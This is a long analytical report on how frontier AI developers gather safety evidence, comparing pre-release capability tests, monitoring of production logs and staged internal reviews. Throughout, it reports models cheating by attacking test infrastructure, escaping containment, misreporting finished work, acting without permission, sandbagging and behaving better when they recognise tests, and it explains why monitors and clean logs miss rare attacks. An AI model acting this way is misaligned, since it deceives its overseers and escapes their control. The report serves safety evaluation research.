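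Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome. In one task, however, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the end of the model's training data. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities while taking it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also built a chain of exploits that took control of the host machine when a hardened browser opened a web page file, and a second chain that gave an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular's independent tests also showed a large gain over Sol.

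OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then released the model in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the general version could review code for security problems but blocked requests to create exploits. Only a small group of testers initially had access to its advanced cyber abilities.

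OpenAI also tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests designed to trick it into helping, up from 59 percent for Sol. Separate classifiers add protection in the released product. Under Bowen and colleagues' scheme, Astra counts as a dangerous model with fairly strong refusals, so it may be offered as a restricted service but not as an open-weight model.

By contrast, both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version fell short of the provisional threshold on all three of OpenAI's new tests of Critical biological ability, which used unpublished laboratory data. For example, when asked to predict which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. These results support an inability argument at the Critical level, but only modestly, because OpenAI set the thresholds with the help of a survey of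 14 experts and expects to revise them.

Monitoring for misconduct would have been misleading here. When OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Astra also drew fewer misalignment flags in simulated coding work. A developer that judged danger by these counts would have considered Astra the safer model, even though it was far more useful to an attacker. Monitoring for misuse might have caught customers asking for exploits, but only after OpenAI had decided which safeguards to apply.

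Testing before release lets a developer reserve the strictest safeguards for the models that need them. A developer that relied on monitoring could instead give every new model the strictest safeguards and relax them as the logs come in, but such safeguards can interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to do so, including during long tasks unrelated to security.

Astra's test results also led OpenAI to pause internal work with the model in August where that work did not yet meet its stricter rules. If OpenAI had waited to test until just before the public release, its staff would have kept using the model without those protections for several more weeks.

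## The case for gathering evidence at every stage instead of at release

OpenAI assessed Astra's cyber abilities four weeks before release, early enough to pause some internal work with the model. A third group would say this was still late, because employees were already using it. In their view, public release is the wrong dividing line between testing and monitoring, since a model can do damage during training or while only employees have access. A test just before release comes too late to prevent that damage, and monitoring customers' use doesn't detect it.

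### Harm before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, makes the argument in full. A developer that merely possesses a powerful model, or uses it in-house, can endanger people who are not its customers. Thieves could copy the model's files, or employees could misuse the model while nobody outside the company knows it exists. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research, copying its own files to outside machines or persuading people to help it. METR thinks this could happen even during training. Testing before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices because the main danger is to the buyer, and it would suit AI too if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

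A footnote in the essay compares how easily a developer can undo each step. The developer can take a dangerous model off its public service or stop employees from using it, but stopping training does not remove the risk of theft, because the model's files still exist. Training is therefore the hardest of these steps to reverse, and it comes first, when the developer knows least about the model.

METR wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. It also wants them to secure existing models' files before developing more powerful ones, and to monitor internal use. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. If the early use of Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic was widespread, this minimum would have required capability tests by February 2026, not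 April.

METR does not think developers should stop evaluating capabilities before release, although the essay recommends these policies "instead of more pre-deployment testing". In the footnotes, METR calls such testing likely necessary for responsible development, but insufficient. It emphasised the other policies because developers had neglected them.

In early 2025 this argument was mostly reasoning about what could happen, but there is now better evidence for part of it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and the misbehaviour of its long-running model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* pointed out that neither case involved a version the public could use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to a new airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board.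 These cases support METR's concern about unintended behaviour, but they are not evidence about theft or misuse by employees. Sabotage of research would be harder to detect than a break-in. According to Transformer, a model that writes its developer's research code could alter a few numbers or hide an inconvenient result.

### Assessing companies instead of releases

METR has since piloted an assessment that does not wait for a release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared confidential information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report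 for each company, and then a public one once the companies had approved which confidential details it could disclose.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). Assessing means and motive requires evidence about the agents' capabilities and propensities, so the method needs tests as well as observation. METR ran its own evaluations and drew on a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic.

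METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The reassuring part of the conclusion is that the agents could not yet make rogue deployments highly robust. Logs alone could not have shown this, because agents that never attempt a rogue deployment leave a clean record whatever their ability.

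The pilot gave METR more independence than earlier arrangements, which let companies review and approve certain evaluation reports before publication. This time companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the disclosure of its information. METR also let companies redact confidential information, and mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its findings, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

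### Evidence before training continues

In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Company policy moved in this direction during 2026. In February, Anthropic introduced periodic risk reports with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company would first do smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

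On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes such rigour hard to achieve.

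The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures in the guidelines. Developers should clean their training data so that models don't earn rewards for cheating. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which that recognition blocks further progress. Finally, they should use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandboxes that contain such models. This last measure is a form of adversarial capability testing, and it checks whether a model can break out early enough for the developer to repair the sandbox.

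The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but on 18 November OpenAI described its approach to all three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment). During research it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and depends heavily on containment and monitoring. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that during internal deployment employees can let the model use the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. This wider access is the strongest reason for repeating the review at each stage. A model that is safe in a sealed computing cluster because it can't reach anything may not be safe on an employee's computer.

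Governments have also turned their attention to development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute offered to help develop best practice but said it was not seeking to impose requirements. Four days later NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these include a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment.

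A check at release is still useful after earlier checks. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests on the finished model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. These findings were about propensity, and OpenAI made them before any customer used the model.

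Outside assessors have begun to work at the earlier stages too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the four claims that Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will examine:

- Nothing in training rewarded models for working against OpenAI.
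- Models don't work against the company even when skilled testers try to provoke them into it.
- No model has tried to do so while employees were using it.
- If a model did reason about doing so, that reasoning would be detectable.

Monitoring records bear most directly on the claim about internal use, but they are hard to interpret without the other kinds of evidence. A lack of recorded attempts is reassuring only if the monitors could have detected one. Even then, it does not show how a model would behave under pressure that never arose in ordinary work.

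### Models that keep learning after the test

Another argument for continuing assessment is that models may change while people use them. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) starts by describing current practice, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), has it evaluated and then deploys it. The model may look up a user's earlier conversations, but its weights stay the same until the developer releases an update. Evaluators can therefore test the same model that customers will use.

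With continual learning, a model would update its own weights as it worked, so evaluators would test a model M, while customers would later use M′, then M″, and so on. In the essay's hypothetical example, a coding assistant passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses requests, and because many of them have good reasons for asking, it learns to refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise the style of a formal evaluation and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. The original test results would then no longer describe the model, even though nobody had attacked it.

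More frequent testing would help, but the model might learn from the tests themselves how to pass them. The essay suggests logging what a model learns, limiting how far it may drift from the version that evaluators examined, and re-evaluating it if it exceeds that limit. The essay says that none of its proposals is fully developed. Choosing what to measure is hard, since a drift limit based on general test scores could have missed the change in OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss, which stopped refusing requests but otherwise lost little.

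Monitoring would be more important for a model that keeps learning during use, but its evidence would also become outdated. Logs from the first month would come from a different model than the one in use in the sixth. They might show that security researchers had been teaching the assistant about exploits. That would be a good reason to test it again, but the logs wouldn't show how well it could now write an exploit.

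The essay's author says continual learning has not arrived at scale for frontier models and thinks it is still fairly far off. For now, the argument applies mainly to separate updates, such as the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview that completed a network no earlier model had finished. Evaluators can test each update as a fixed model.

### Who decides, and when

A release date has one practical advantage over continuous assessment, which is that somebody has to make a decision about a particular model, with the evidence ready by a set time. Under continuous assessment, a worrying finding may prompt another study while the work continues. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, argues for keeping the main barrier at release. It compares AI developers to drug laboratories, which may experiment with dangerous compounds but must show that a drug is safe before it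 reaches pharmacies. METR would reply that society already requires strict security from people who study dangerous pathogens, long before any product exists.

That reply addresses the drug analogy but leaves the problem of responsibility unresolved. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, but notes that none of the projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors also have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

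Supporters of staged evidence can answer by attaching a decision to each stage, as OpenAI's guidelines do for training. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review a training run's safety case, and that each should be able to veto the run. The guidelines also say that the executives in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and that the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

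These rules specify who must decide, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the training to go ahead. Mowshowitz also wants the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that depends less on managers' judgement. A developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights of a checkpoint. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The rule would cover model families that are substantially more capable than the last model to complete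 its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. This would restore a fixed object and a date, and move both ahead of internal use. It would not guarantee that the developer tested well during the wait. It would also need adapting for models that learn in use, since every update would produce a new fingerprint.

In December 2026 Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub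 Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Adversarial testers try to bring out these gains, so a developer that relied on perplexity alone could pass a dangerous limit without noticing.

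## What logs of ordinary use can show about what a model is able to do

Production logs play some role in all three positions. They are direct evidence of how a model tends to behave and of everyday misuse, but they are evidence of a capability only when a user happened to give the model a task that required it.

### Attempts and successes

The earlier formula for successful attacks can be shortened to two factors, with getting past the safeguards counted as part of the second:

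successes per conversation = (attempts per conversation) × (chance that an attempt succeeds at that user's skill)

A capability threshold concerns the chance of success alone, for someone skilled who makes a serious effort.

As an invented example, suppose that one conversation in 10 million contains an attempt at something catastrophic, and that these attempts succeed 1 percent of the time for ordinary users and 30 percent of the time for experts.

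| Conversations | Expected attempts | Expected successes if ordinary users make every attempt | Expected successes if experts make every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 | 30 |

A million conversations will probably contain no attempt. A billion will contain about a hundred, and if ordinary users make all of them, there is still a 37 percent chance that none succeeds. In practice, both ordinary users and experts make attempts. If one attempt in a hundred comes from an expert, the expected number of successes in a billion conversations is 1.29. With a much weaker model, where an expert has only a 2 percent chance of success, it would be 1.01. Nobody could tell the two models apart by counting successes in a billion conversations, although an expert is fifteen times as likely to succeed with the stronger one.

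An analyst could get a better estimate by also finding the failed attempts and dividing successes by total attempts. This rate doesn't depend on how rare attempts are, but it is an average over everyone who tried, and experts barely affect it. The analyst would have to identify the experts and study their attempts separately, and in this example there would be only one.

Even one success in the logs proves that the model has the ability. Logs do sometimes contain such proof. For example, Anthropic found an espionage campaign in its own logs (see "Whether monitoring sees enough and acts in time"). It is harder to decide what to conclude when nobody finds a success.

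Real logs confirm that success depends on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise at the task, and judged whether the session had achieved what the user wanted. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed work. Among sessions of similar kind and value, novices reached verified success 15 percent of the time, and users rated intermediate or higher did so 28 to 33 percent of the time. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success in 4 percent of cases and experts in 15 percent.

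These differences are much smaller than the thirtyfold gap in the invented example, and intermediate users did almost as well as experts. The two ratings also came from the same transcripts, so a user who sounded competent may have been more likely to get credit for a success. So average users may give a fair idea of what a model can do in routine programming. But a serious attacker can also retrain the model. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, the model's score on long-form questions about biological threats rose from zero to above the expert baseline, and logs of ordinary use would contain nothing comparable.

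### Use lags behind ability

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how people use AI agents with how the agents perform in tests. The company measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one run in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

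Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly. METR's figure is the time a human would need for a task, while the logs record how long the model actually ran, and a fast model might finish a task that takes a person five hours in well under an hour. Also, in METR's tests, no user interrupts the model and its mistakes have no real consequences.

Even so, Anthropic concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of the evidence came from logs, which showed that the longest working times grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. This suggests that users were gradually making use of ability that was already there. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Logs can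 therefore give a hint that a model has unused ability, but finding out how much requires giving it harder tasks.

The study also shows how usage statistics could miss a skilled attacker. Besides Claude Code, Anthropic examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its API, the service through which other software uses the model. It had no reliable way to link these actions into sessions, so a break-in spread over many requests would look like unrelated steps. Its privacy tool also discards any group of similar actions that comes from too few customers. These statistics therefore could not rule out rare attacks, although misuse investigators can use other tools.

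Some of the riskiest groups of actions involved building hidden backdoors to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. If so, some of the strongest evidence of dangerous ability in the logs came from tests of the model.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a developer has monitored *n* conversations and found no dangerous success, and suppose its monitor would have recognised one (see "What a monitor needs before an absence of alerts counts as evidence"). If each conversation has the same small chance *p* of containing a success, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

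*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95 percent limit on clean test results described earlier, which statisticians call the rule of three.

In the invented example with ordinary users, a million clean conversations would put the success rate below three per million. The true rate is one per billion, so that bound is 3,000 times too high. A billion clean conversations would lower it to three per billion. If the analyst also knew that those conversations contained a hundred attempts, the rule would put the success rate per attempt below 3 percent. That conclusion would be sound for the people who tried, but it wouldn't apply to experts, whose success rate is 30 percent, because at most one or two of those people were experts.

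Nine failed attempts by experts would be enough to rule out a 30 percent success rate, since a model with that rate would fail all nine only about 4 percent of the time (0.7^9). A test team can make nine attempts itself. If one conversation in ten million is an attempt, and experts make one attempt in a hundred, a developer would need about nine billion conversations to collect nine expert attempts, and would then have to identify them in the logs.

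Engineers met a similar problem with aircraft software. At NASA in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long one would have to run a program, without examining how it works inside, to confirm that it fails at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this standard would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure, which would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. In general, supporting a claim of one failure per 100 million hours takes more than 100 million hours of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

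If an analyst starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then after *n* clean conversations the chance that the next *m* will all be clean is roughly *n*/(*n* + *m*). A billion clean conversations therefore give only even odds that the next billion will all be clean. If traffic then grows tenfold, the chance that the next ten billion will all be clean is about 9 percent. An analyst with good grounds for expecting a low failure rate would get better odds, but those grounds would have to come from outside the record, such as from a capability test that the model failed.

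AI developers can collect experience far faster than aircraft makers because millions of people use the same model at once, but few of them attempt an attack. Butler and Finelli's calculation also assumes that the chance of failure stays constant from one input to the next. Attackers break that assumption because they search for inputs that work and change their approach when one fails. A clean record from before a capable group became interested in a model is therefore weak evidence about what will happen afterwards.

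### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A failed attempt can still be informative if someone measures how close it came to succeeding. A model's reply to the same request can vary, so a jailbreak (a request worded to get past safeguards) may fail 99 times and work on the hundredth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimated this probability for each request in a small set and used the estimates to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

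They found that the most effective requests get better in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. Then, for large *n*,

−log Q(*n*) ≈ C × *n*^(−α)

where C and α are constants. Jones and colleagues estimated them from the ten most effective requests in each sample. Their reason for expecting this pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set.

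As an invented example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in a thousand has at least 10^−3. Increasing *n* tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, reduces the exponent from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If the pattern holds, each further tenfold increase reduces it by a quarter again, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The best request among 100,000 would therefore work about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for the best in the sample.

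Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of requests can forecast the risk among a much larger number, using requests for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote the requests. Forecasts of the risk among 90,000 requests, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, forecasts of the single most effective request came that close 72 percent of the time. Forecasts that are too low give a developer false confidence, and these were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

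Even if each request has only a tiny chance of success, thousands of requests can make at least one success likely. A developer that tests each jailbreak once and sees only refusals would miss this risk.

Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic to measure how close the model is to an unwanted act, and using it to forecast how long the model can stay in use at low risk. This could make monitoring more useful by warning a developer before the act first occurs. The developer would usually have to run the same requests many times to estimate the probabilities, though the researchers propose ways to reduce the computation needed.

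The misuse experiments forecast how often a model will reveal information it already has. Most of them measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword. They help predict whether requests will get past the safeguards, but are much less useful for predicting how far an expert would get in a long attack once the model was complying. The sampled requests and the requests in the forecast also came from the same source, and no attacker adapted to the model's replies.

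The experiments also did not extend beyond sets a thousand times as large as the sample. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of requests, since this takes only slightly more extrapolation on their graph. Butler and Finelli give a reason for caution with the example of a system that runs several versions of a program at once and fails only if at least two go wrong together. An engineer who assumes that the versions fail independently might expect this once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still most likely reveal no joint failure, so the engineer would not discover the mistake. A formula that fits common failures may likewise not fit rare ones, and checking it would require the data it was meant to replace.

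### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Logs can also help a developer test a model that it has not released. OpenAI's method for this, which it calls Deployment Simulation, appears in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and in a shorter account, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It works as follows:

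1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Another model grades the replies for a fixed list of known misbehaviours, and the resulting rates serve as forecasts.
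5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours in about 1.3 million conversations with four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven concerned harmful replies, such as hateful content or encouragement of a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's output. None of the 20 was a measure of how well a model could develop a weapon or break into a network.

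The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The researchers also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a method OpenAI already used, which consists of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12, and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's advantage was smaller across all 27 comparable cases, where it was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

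The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated setting and the real product, and estimate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now. But they also applied it retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the first model to show the behaviour, and found that the automated audit would have detected the problem before release.

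The results also did not support the researchers' main preregistered hypothesis, that the simulation would beat a simple forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). It did better where behaviour had changed most, coming closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There was some support for a hypothesis that it would predict exact rates better than Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error after seeing the outcomes. They had also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

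The choice of conversations limits what the logs can show about capability more than these errors do. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, OpenAI employees, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file from the forecasts. Someone planning an attack has an obvious reason not to share data, and would probably prefer the API or a coding tool for an automated break-in.

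OpenAI also doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In the invented example, attempts are at least 50 times rarer than that, and successes are rarer still. A larger sample would make rarer behaviours measurable, and Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. But the requests would still come from people using the older model, who had little reason to ask for things it couldn't do. The forecasts also depended on a single reply, while AISI's simulated network attack had 32 steps.

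A developer could better estimate a new model's capability by collecting attacks from its logs that failed against the old model and running them in full with the new one. This capability test would usefully supplement the usual ones because the requests would be real, but it would measure only what the new model could do for those particular attackers.

Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested than conventional tests do. Models can often recognise a test, and may then behave better or even hide an ability on purpose (see "Whether adversarial testing finds a model's upper limit"). According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as evaluations when asked to sort transcripts. Williams and colleagues report that it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of conventional tests as evaluations. The simulated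 conversations seem real because they begin with what real users wrote. A test near the limit of a model's ability is hard to make as convincing, because it has to ask for something that real users seldom request.

The method also works for agents, but they are harder to simulate because their actions affect other systems. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model simulate the tools, so the new model never touched live systems. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code, earlier tool results and other aids, a judge model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance. Without these aids, it did so 11.6 percent of the time. Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Estimates based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor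 of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

Deployment Simulation therefore makes logs useful before release, chiefly for estimating propensity. OpenAI calls it "a complement to, not a replacement for, adversarial evaluations".

### Searching logs for unknown problems

A fixed list of behaviours can't include a problem that nobody has thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search that doesn't need such a list. OpenAI had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

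In one conversation, a user who had just felt an earthquake asked where it was centred. ChatGPT described a different earthquake from outdated sources, then insisted that there had been no recent one in the user's area. In another, it promised to work in the background and deliver the result later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In a third, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all their data. When the judges grouped such problems by model, they also found differences that users had already complained about, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone.

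These discoveries are useful, and testers might well have missed them. They all concern what the model tended to do in everyday conversations, or abilities it claimed but lacked. None revealed a dangerous ability that earlier tests had overlooked. The method is also poorly suited to finding one, because it starts from dissatisfied users, and an attacker who has obtained a working exploit has no reason to be dissatisfied.

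The judges flagged one user who appeared to be preparing a scam. ChatGPT first cautioned this user against asking another person for money, then polished a message that asked for a gift card. The judges noticed the case because of the distress the user described in the messages meant for the other person, and Sheahan calls the discovery "a fortunate catch".

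## Whether adversarial testing finds a model's upper limit

Logs of ordinary use rarely contain a serious attempt at a dangerous task, so a developer has to test its model on the task to learn whether the model could do it. The result's usefulness depends on how close the testers come to the best performance anyone could get from the model.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A success in a test proves that a model has an ability, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may have misunderstood the prompt, lacked a tool, run out of time or held back.

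*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would lead it to give such answers, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French-English dictionary. One reasonable prompt that works is enough to prove that the model possesses the capability, while proving that it doesn't would require ruling out every reasonable prompt.

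This definition leaves out abilities that only retraining would bring out, which also matter if attackers can get hold of the model's files.

### Where the elicitation gap comes from

The wording of a request can change the result for no obvious reason. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, on several models and found that even unrelated text sometimes raised scores. Different prompts worked for different models, so testers can't assume that the best prompt for one model is the best for another.

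Tools widen the gap because they let a model act on its answers. A model with a command line can run its code, read any error messages and try again. Testers can also place the model inside a scaffold (software that guides it through repeated steps) or have several copies criticise each other's work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that found such techniques can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training would.

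More computing time per attempt also helps. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit on the simulated network, so its success rate there underestimates what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve. An attacker can also make more attempts, although these tend to fail in similar ways.

Further training can produce the largest changes, as OpenAI found when it trained gpt-oss to stop refusing questions about biological threats. Training can also help a model that never refused. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, a model that was not deliberately underperforming gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions after training on a single worked answer. But training may teach a skill as well as reveal one. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after training on one winning game, because their opponent always played the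 same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that retraining can't show how much a model would gain from tools, a scaffold, or a very large training run that taught it something new. Testers have to try these separately.

The part of the gap that is hardest to measure comes from methods nobody has invented yet. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that no test team can match the work of the whole machine-learning research community over the coming years. A developer can forecast how much new methods will add to the model's capabilities and leave a margin, or it can repeat the tests as methods improve. Repeating the tests works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, because only then can the developer respond to a bad result. Redwood Research calls this monitoring of capabilities, but it involves rerunning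 tests rather than reading logs.

### The British institute's protocol

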